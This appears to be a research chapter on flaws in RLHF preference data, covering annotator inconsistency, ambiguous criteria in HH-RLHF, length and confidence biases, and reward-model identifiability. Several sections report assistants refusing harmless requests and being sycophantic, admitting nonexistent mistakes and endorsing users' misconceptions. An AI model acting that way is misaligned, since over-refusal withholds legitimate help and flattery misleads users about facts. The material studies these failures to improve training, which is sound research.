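Sometimes the problem comes from the form or from how someone fills it in, which Ghafouri and colleagues call a measurement artefact. An experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Smith reports that 4.7% answered "don't know" when the question didn't offer that option, and 22.4% did when it was offered. The form without the option had therefore recorded many people who had no position as liberals, moderates or conservatives.

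A comparison interface that doesn't allow ties makes annotators choose even when they have no preference. The annotators in *Peering Through Preferences* had an "equal" button and used it for 31% of their pairs. Without it, they would have had to pick a winner in each of those pairs, and a reward model would have learned from those choices as if they were preferences.

Developers can find artefacts by showing the same two responses in swapped positions, which catches annotators who always click on the left one, and by including items with an obvious answer. They can run both checks without a theory of what annotators value, so artefacts are the easiest of these problems to deal with.

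### Ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all of this in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies out of 100. The team looked for pairs where the same annotator had scored replies to two nearly identical prompts. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare them. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

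That figure is less reliable than it looks. In 71 of the 136 pairs, the model's two replies were not identical, so an annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix also gives a count of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, without properly explaining why the two counts differ.

The strictest filter, which required the same prompt, reply and model, left 44 pairs. One annotator had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 pairs by hand:

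| Classification | Pairs | What the annotator scored | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer on whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders are not good people | 63 and 85 |

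The 57% is a share of 44 inconsistent pairs, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. The researchers also sorted the pairs using their own sense of what a person could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. But a stock greeting might seem pleasant in one conversation and lazy in another. The repeated scores show that the annotator's ratings were unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that their explanation for the instability is an interpretation.

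In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, again out of 100. The team found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three of the pairs differed only in wording. For those three, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two requests about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator rated 100 and 0.

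In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request to be worse than the other, and 7.9% of the ratings clearly reversed that order. For instance, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse. In the team's own survey, two of the 15 participants changed a score by 15 points or more when only the wording changed.

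The paper reports that filtering out annotators with high inconsistency ratios flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. An annotator's inconsistency ratio is the variance of their ratings within one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of the same number of ratings drawn at random from everything they rated. Annotators below the median ratio rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did.

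This ratio is computed from an annotator's scores on different requests, not from repeated ratings of the same request. An annotator who gives every privacy request 95 gets a ratio near zero, while one who gives the mild ones 30 and the serious ones 90 gets a much higher ratio and may just be reading more carefully. So the 13-point difference could mean that unstable annotators are more permissive, or that people who distinguish mild requests from serious ones give lower scores on average. The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. The appendix counts 17 prompts that flip when the panels include only the low-ratio half of annotators, and 11 when they include only the high-ratio half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, and filtering out the high-ratio half would flip about 11% of prompts.

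All of these are ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator who scores two replies 60 and 80 today and 40 and 60 tomorrow has lowered both scores by 20 points but would choose the same reply each time. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they call it an open question whether that would help.

### Asking the same person twice

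Researchers rarely ask people to repeat their comparisons of chatbot responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, reports one such retest. Participants took queries from their own ChatGPT history and compared an answer that drew on their stored memories with one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response for 51 of the pairs (68%).

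The participants judged answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, so a real preference should have been easier to form than in most annotation work. The scale included "about the same", and switching to it counted as a failure to repeat, so someone choosing among the five options at random would have matched about 40% of the time rather than 50%. With only ten people, the measured repeat rate could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

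People were more likely to stick with a strong preference than a weak one. They kept their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called a response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The team responded by evaluating its models only on the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons that had a winner. Developers who reduce such grades to wins and losses therefore lose some evidence of which choices people would repeat.

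Retests in other fields show that how consistently people answer depends heavily on the task. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert parsed medieval Latin documents whose stock phrases recurred weeks or months later, so the expert often decided the same point again with no record of the earlier decision.

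| Task | Time between answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions (Converse) | About two years | About 65% took the same side |
| Chatbot responses (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Three days | 68% preferred the same response |
| Kidney patients, controversial pairs (Boerstler and colleagues) | Within two weeks | 86–88% of answers matched the person's usual choice |
| Kidney patients, uncontroversial pairs (Boerstler and colleagues) | Within two weeks | About 99% matched the usual choice |
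| Latin grammar (*Correction as Annotation*) | Weeks or months | 99.3–100% of decisions matched |

The kidney figures use a more generous measure, since a person's answers match their own most common answer at least half the time by definition. A score of 86% on that measure means that two answers from the same person agree roughly three times in four or more. That is still above the chatbot result, though the comparison is rough.

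Instability also need not be random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function in the story, then repeat the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was much the same both times, but shifted by one step. The study is limited to one reader and an unusual task, but it is a reason not to assume that every changed answer is random.

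### Averaging and better noise models

The standard reply is that unreliable answers don't matter because they average out, which is right if those answers are purely random. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators prefer A and the other 70 toss a coin. A would get 65 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about four, and would lose fewer than one in a thousand such votes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, gives a real example of how steady the total can be even when individual answers are inconsistent. It repeatedly split its data into random halves, estimated the preferences in each, and found split-half reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966, where 1 would be perfect.

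Individual changes in ratings can cancel out in a group average, but shared biases don't. PluriHarms contains an example of each. On the reverse-engineering requests, 22% of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points between the two wordings, yet the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual changes cancelled out. On the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two reactor requests are equivalent, the 15-point gap comes from the wording.

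Bias like this can also reverse a vote. Among 100 annotators, 60 might have no view and click on the longer response, B. If 30 of the 40 who do have a view prefer A, B still wins by 70 to 30. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to favour length.

Statisticians can answer that a richer noise model, with a separate error rate for each annotator or item, would account for all this. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view, but reply that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment. They argue that a developer should discard a non-attitude because there is no preference behind the answer, while a constructed preference depends on wording but still carries information as long as the wording stays fixed.

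There is a more basic difficulty, which is that ordinary preference data can't pin such a model down. Go back to the vote of 75 to 25, and suppose that a share $\epsilon$ of annotators answer at random. The formula becomes

$$0.75 = \frac{\epsilon}{2} + (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(d).$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, the score gap $d$ is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, it is $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$, because 55 of the 60 people with a view then prefer A. Both versions fit the vote exactly, but with a penalty weight of 1 and even starting odds, the first leads to a policy that gives A 75% of the time and the second to one that gives A 92% of the time.

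If $\epsilon$, the share of choices made at random, were the same for every prompt, a developer could detect it in the data, since with $\epsilon = 0.4$ no response's expected share of the votes could exceed 80%. Christiano's team assumed a constant share of 10%. But if people have views about medical advice and none about greetings, $\epsilon$ varies from prompt to prompt, and a developer needs other information to estimate it, most obviously answers to repeated questions. Someone who wants a richer noise model therefore needs much the same data that the critics ask for.

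### Inattention and weak preferences

Inattention is a simpler explanation, and it surely accounts for some cases, such as the score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The kidney study is the best evidence that it doesn't account for most. Boerstler and colleagues threw out every session in which a participant failed an attention check, and the controversial pairs still produced unstable answers. Restricting the analysis to slower answers didn't raise stability either. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1, whereas careless answers should have been faster.

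The same study supports the most interesting defence of current practice, which is that an annotator who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a reward model correctly records it as one. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained, and used these weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, participants' answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. On this reading, "slightly better" choices flip more often because the annotator values the two responses almost equally.

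Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that the same 75% could arise in other ways, which are hard to tell apart by retesting. An annotator with a steady 75% tendency gives the same answer twice with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$. A group in which a quarter of people have fixed views and the rest toss coins also repeats itself 62.5% of the time. A third round of questions doesn't help if one counts only how often people repeat themselves, because those rates are still identical in the two cases. The cases first differ in the fourth round, when people with the steady tendency split their answers two and two 21% of the time, compared with 28% in the mixed group. Converse had three rounds, which may be part of why the argument over his data went on so long.

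It also matters what the other 25% depends on. If an annotator picks B when tired, training produces a slightly smaller score gap. If the annotator picks B whenever B appears first or uses a technical term, the choice partly reflects the interface. The weights a person gives to different considerations may also change over time. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each day's session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible patient pairs. Two models of different people agreed on 73%, and two models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on 89%. Agreement was therefore only about 7 percentage points higher for the same person than for different people, although ordinary noise around fixed weights could explain some of the shortfall from 89%.

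Measuring how consistently annotators choose would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between, and including an "unsure" option in the interface. For a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds \$250 to a budget of \$5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to estimate how reliable a whole dataset is, but it gives only a rough estimate for each individual. With 20 repeats, an annotator who would match their first choice 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%.

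## Which question the annotator was answering

An annotator who would make the same choice every time may still be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. "Which response is better?" leaves open in what respect, for whom, and whether to answer as oneself, on the user's behalf or as the company's representative. Take two answers to a question about back pain. Answer A is warm and says the pain will probably pass, while answer B is dry and tells the user to see a doctor if it lasts. A click on A could mean any of four things:

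| Reading of the click | Question the annotator answered | Who could show that the annotator was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liking | Which answer do I like more? | Hardly anyone |
| Prediction | Which would the person asking like more? | People who ask such questions |
| Judgement against a norm | Which fits the guidelines better? | Whoever wrote the guidelines |
| Belief | Which is more accurate? | A doctor |

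The stored comparison is the same in all four cases, but developers can steer annotators towards one reading by how they word the question. Coyne's examples are asking what fits company policy, which invites annotators to apply the designers' standard; asking what most people would find offensive, which invites a prediction; and adding "given what you know", which invites a factual judgement. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two very specific instructions for AI judges. One is to decide whether a response is harmful, with a list of what to look for, such as help with an illegal act. The other is to decide which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, with a note that readers often upvote whatever is entertaining. A judge following the second instruction should pick an entertaining answer even if it would rate the other one as more accurate.

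Instructions to human annotators are often less specific. InstructGPT's annotators were asked to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that this leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, their own sense of these words or the community's. Different annotators will then apply different standards, which he suggests may partly explain why they so often disagree.

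### Two questions in one dataset

HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of comparisons from Anthropic, combines answers to two questions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the response that was more helpful and honest. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model, for instance into helping plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response, which counts as the worse one in training. The dataset's first portion has about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

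A reward model trained on both gets a prompt, a winner and a loser, without the question that the worker was answering. Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock. Response A explains it and response B declines. Asked which is more helpful, 90% of workers choose A, and asked which is less harmful, 90% choose B. If a share $w$ of the comparisons comes from the helpfulness task, A's share of the wins is

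$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8\,w.$$

With equal amounts of data, $P$ is 50%, and the reward model scores the two responses equally, although workers had a clear favourite on each question. With $w = 0.7$, A wins 66% of the time, and a policy that starts at even odds and trains with a penalty weight of 0.1 then explains lock-picking 99.9% of the time. With $w = 0.3$, it declines just as often. The model's behaviour depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected. The fit averages over the task, which is hidden context here, much as it averages over people who disagree.

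In practice, the prompt usually shows which task the annotator was doing. A prompt about planning a bank robbery almost certainly came from the harmlessness task, so a reward model can learn to favour refusals for prompts like that and full answers for others. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind, while models trained on a mixture learned to handle both. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. The criterion is hard to infer mainly when a prompt could have come from either task, like the one about the lock.

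Some of the team's early assistants handled prompts of this sort badly, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a flat refusal already scores very well on a harmful request. Workers in the harmlessness task also kept choosing the worse response, so later turns of those conversations rarely contained a good one. The team designed the task this way to explore the models' weaknesses as fully as possible. Using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. Other researchers had similar trouble with the dataset, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of it, cites evidence that training on these preferences can make a model refuse harmless requests.

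Developers can easily avoid this loss because they know which task each comparison came from. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained some assistants only on helpfulness data and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. A developer could also train a separate reward model for each question and combine their scores with explicit weights, which someone would have to choose deliberately.

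### When "helpful" means different things

Separating the two tasks does not settle what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychologists who design tests distinguish the construct, what they want to measure, from the indicator, the question they use to measure it. The question should work the same way for everyone who answers it. When it doesn't, psychologists call the problem measurement non-invariance.

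Suppose a user writes that their mother has just been diagnosed with diabetes. Response A explains the disease, and response B is kind and reassuring. All 100 annotators agree that A is more informative and B more supportive. If 60 of them read "helpful" as informative and 40 read it as supportive, A wins by 60 to 40. The reward model then puts A ahead by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, the same margin as if the annotators had disagreed about the responses themselves. If 60 of the next 100 annotators read "helpful" as supportive, B wins, even though they judge the two responses just as the first group did.

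Asking the same people again doesn't reveal the problem, because each of these annotators could give the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or using a statistical method called differential item functioning. This method tests whether people from different groups answer an item differently even when they are alike on the trait in question. It requires several questions per criterion and a record of who answered them, but the usual data contain only a prompt, a winner and a loser. Another way to find out is to replace the word with specific questions. In the diabetes example, asking which response is more informative would turn the 60-to-40 split into 100 to 0.

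The remedy depends on why people disagree. A developer may reasonably train a personalised model if people want different things from an assistant. But if they only read one word differently, the developer would be treating a difference in interpretation as a difference in preference, and the 40 who chose the reassuring response might get reassurance when they ask about a tax form.

The HH-RLHF workers mostly used their own definitions, which left plenty of room for such differences. Bai and colleagues hoped that a variety of views would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. They selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. They later found that their own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for the summaries that Stiennon's team had collected under close supervision. Careless work,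 difficult comparisons and different readings of "helpful" could all produce a low figure, and we can't distinguish these causes from the agreement rate alone. The rate also matters only if there is a shared standard. Coyne notes that agreement is a poor test of quality when annotators are supposed to represent a population with varied views.

### Length, confidence and style

Annotators may also have a clear criterion but judge it by something easier to see. In the work by Stiennon's team, for example, annotators chose longer summaries more often, and length is easier to check than coverage. Annotators can also mistake confidence for accuracy. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by having language models write more and less assertive answers. Annotators were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive ones, even though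 the task asked them to look for errors. A precise question therefore helps only if annotators can answer it. The study also found that factuality had too little weight in overall preference scores, and found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

The HH-RLHF workers had been told that lying isn't helpful, but Anthropic's researchers did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. One test of the resulting reward models used a question about how a US presidential election works. In the better response, the assistant admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while in the worse one it gave a fluent explanation with wrong numbers. The reward models scored the fluent response much higher. The researchers had written that response themselves, and it probably differed from anything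 in the training data, so the result is more direct evidence of a weakness in the reward models than of a mistake by the workers.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how much such features affect the scores of an open reward model. They compared a version trained on HH-RLHF and other data with an earlier version trained only on the other data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant. With HH-RLHF, the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The comparisons thus taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, but it still rewarded eloquence. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone also made the reward model contradict the human choices more often.

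Even after training, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noise in the dataset. The two models may also interpret "helpful" and "harmless" similarly to each other but differently from the workers, which would fit these figures equally well.

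Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tried to predict the HH-RLHF choices with ten language models. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models stayed below 0.74 when they had only the text. Adding four simple measurements (length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84, though each measurement had little effect on its own. A measurement that predicts choices may still reflect a good reason for them. Refusing is often right in the harmlessness task, and similarity to the prompt may mean that a response stayed on topic.

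### Agreement with the user

The most closely studied of these features is whether a response agrees with the user. Sycophancy is agreement or praise when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27 percentage points.

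To see whether preference data encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted the model

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of the feature. This predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances.

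No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can amplify even a small effect. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a weight of $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, the optimal policy would give the favoured response 92% of the time if the two responses differed in nothing else. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so only an experiment can show what optimisation does.

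Sharma and colleagues ran several experiments with the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but the language model was already sycophantic before this training began. When the team instead sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest score, two of the three forms they measured decreased.

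They also stated the criterion explicitly, by starting each conversation that the reward model scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic responses. After training, the model could therefore distinguish truthful responses from merely agreeable ones, but it had to be prompted to favor the truthful ones.

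In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

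The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. One who chose the sycophantic response may have believed it, and that factual error would not show whether people enjoy agreement. A user with the same misconception might choose the same response because it is flattering. Better-informed annotators would make fewer factual errors, but they wouldn't help if the developer is collecting the choices of flattered users.

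### Agreement in three datasets

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) examines whether people prefer agreement in general or mainly when the user is right. In three datasets of human choices, a language model graded each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (an explicit endorsement) and sorted the claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

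| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the user | Real users comparing models | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
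| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the difference between datasets comes from pairs whose responses were equally agreeable. Among the other pairs, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This qualifies the earlier result from the same dataset, because users' beliefs are often correct and a good response will then match them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted agreement that the grader considered inappropriate. It was only slightly more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that models learn to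 flatter because annotators like agreement. They also warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, annotators may prefer agreement for good reasons and models trained on their choices may still learn to agree in general.

Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, with the larger gap on invalid moral claims. The authors suggest that the datasets' collection methods gave people different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the response they personally prefer, and may be voting on whether it took their side in a quarrel. Community Alignment annotators take part in a project about diverse values and may think more about how an assistant ought to respond. On this account, Chatbot Arena mostly records what people like, and Community Alignment is closer to recording judgements against a norm, while the HH-RLHF workers were playing a user whose problem they didn't have. The effect of stakes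 is also consistent with this explanation. As the stakes of a claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The comparison can't show that the roles caused these differences, because the datasets also differ in many other ways. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. Its two responses usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better written. Language is an unlikely explanation, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment is still only 0.7 points. But Community Alignment's American annotators favoured agreement by 10.1 points when they judged responses to false factual claims. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to different instructions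 and show them the same pairs of responses.

The smaller figures are also uncertain. The team reported results for any category with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size a gap has a standard error of roughly five to seven points, so the true gap behind the −2.3 figure may well be zero. The grader is another source of error. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. But when the team tried two other language models as graders, any two of the three picked the same response as more agreeable, or both called a tie, only 54% to 61% of the time. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Random grading errors tend to shrink such gaps, so the true ones may be larger.

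### What an AI judge takes a value to mean

Replacing the annotator with an AI judge doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the judge also has to interpret words like "supportive". Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team also used an opposite rubric, which typically rewarded correcting the user.

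They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 rubrics. The model wrote eight responses to every prompt, the judge scored them, and training made the above-average ones more likely. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the rubrics favoring the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for training with a neutral judge. The rate was higher for the value than for its opposite in all 20 pairs, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. The average difference was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended.

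The team had deliberately picked values likely to encourage agreement. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, emphasising some of them increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as "realistic expectations", reduced it. So the experiment shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens. The effect was also small considering how bluntly some rubrics favoured agreement, although a larger model or longer training might give a different result.

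Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose for every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Long conversations about a person's life raised the rate by about two points, even when that person was not the user, while equally long conversations about science and mathematics lowered it slightly.

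These models had already been through their developers' training, so the experiment can't isolate what they learned from human comparisons. The users were synthetic and stated their views more clearly than most real people do, which probably exaggerates the effect. The test messages also contained no valid claims, so a model that simply became more agreeable towards a user it knew something about had no chance to agree correctly.

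## What comparisons leave undetermined about a reward function

Developers turn annotators' choices into a reward function, which gives each response to each prompt a number. Many different reward functions fit the same choices, even if annotators have real preferences, understand the question in the same way and answer it honestly. More comparisons narrow the range, but only up to a point. Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on what the developer uses the numbers for.

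### A score without a zero

The Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point open, and does so separately for every prompt. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) - r(x,B) - c(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B),$$

so every predicted choice stays the same. The shift could be 5 for one prompt and −40 for the next. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and it may belong to a worse answer than a score of −2 on another prompt. Setting one overall average to zero, as the InstructGPT team did for human-written demonstrations, can't remove differences between prompts.

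This ambiguity does no harm in ordinary RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $c(x)$. In the formula for $\pi^*$, adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

The ambiguity matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large pool of training examples. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six reward models. Responses selected by the original scores had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each response's score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which doesn't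 change any ranking within a prompt. The average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The original scores therefore did contain information about which prompts had better answers. This was true even for three models trained only on comparisons, although the Bradley–Terry loss didn't require it. Presumably the networks had learned features of good answers that carry over from one prompt to another, but a developer can't count on this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match each prompt's average rating as well, the selected responses improved by about 0.12 points at the larger of two sizes. The version trained without the averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so the usual accuracy test would have favoured the model that selected worse responses.

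Annotators can supply a zero point if the form lets them reject both responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, define a response's score as the log odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. Suppose 72 of 100 annotators choose A on one prompt, 24 choose B and 4 reject both, while on another prompt the numbers are 30, 10 and 60. A beats B by three to one on both prompts, so the gap between their scores is $\ln 3$ each time. But A's score is $\ln(72/4) \approx 2.89$ on the first prompt and $\ln(30/60) \approx -0.69$ on the second, where most annotators rejected both responses.

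Rho and Lee used scores on which zero means "good enough for this prompt" to decide when a system should decline to answer. Their system let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than one that always returned its highest-scoring response. But people may set a stricter standard for a factual question than for a poem, so a score of zero may not represent the same quality for both.

### Noise as the unit of measurement

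The size of a gap also depends on an assumption. Suppose an annotator sees the quality of each response with some error, and the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with spread $s$. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{s}\right).$$

Training sets $s$ to 1, so a gap of 1.10 means A's advantage is 1.10 times the spread of the errors. Halving the errors or doubling an annotator's reliability number $k$ makes the reward model learn a gap of 2.20 for the same two answers. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution instead, a 75% vote gives a gap of 0.67.

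Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the randomness could come entirely from which annotators are drawn. If each annotator were perfectly consistent but had a personal bias, drawing annotators at random would produce the same formula.

One unknown value of $s$ for the whole dataset does little harm. Doubling every score affects the optimal policy exactly as halving the penalty weight $\beta$ does, and developers tune $\beta$ anyway. But if annotators judge arithmetic carefully and greetings carelessly, the same advantage of one response over another produces a large score gap for arithmetic and a small one for greetings, and no single $\beta$ corrects both. Votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that the unit varies. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fits these votes with a separate multiplier on the score gap for each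 kind of relation between two models. The multipliers persist after controlling for prompt topic, though the analysis sorts topics only into broad categories.

Developers could let the noise differ from response to response, but then the comparisons no longer fix the scale of the scores, because multiplying all the scores and noise by the same positive number changes no prediction. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that two yes-or-no labels per response are enough to fix the scale if the noise is normally distributed. The labels could record whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is at least good.

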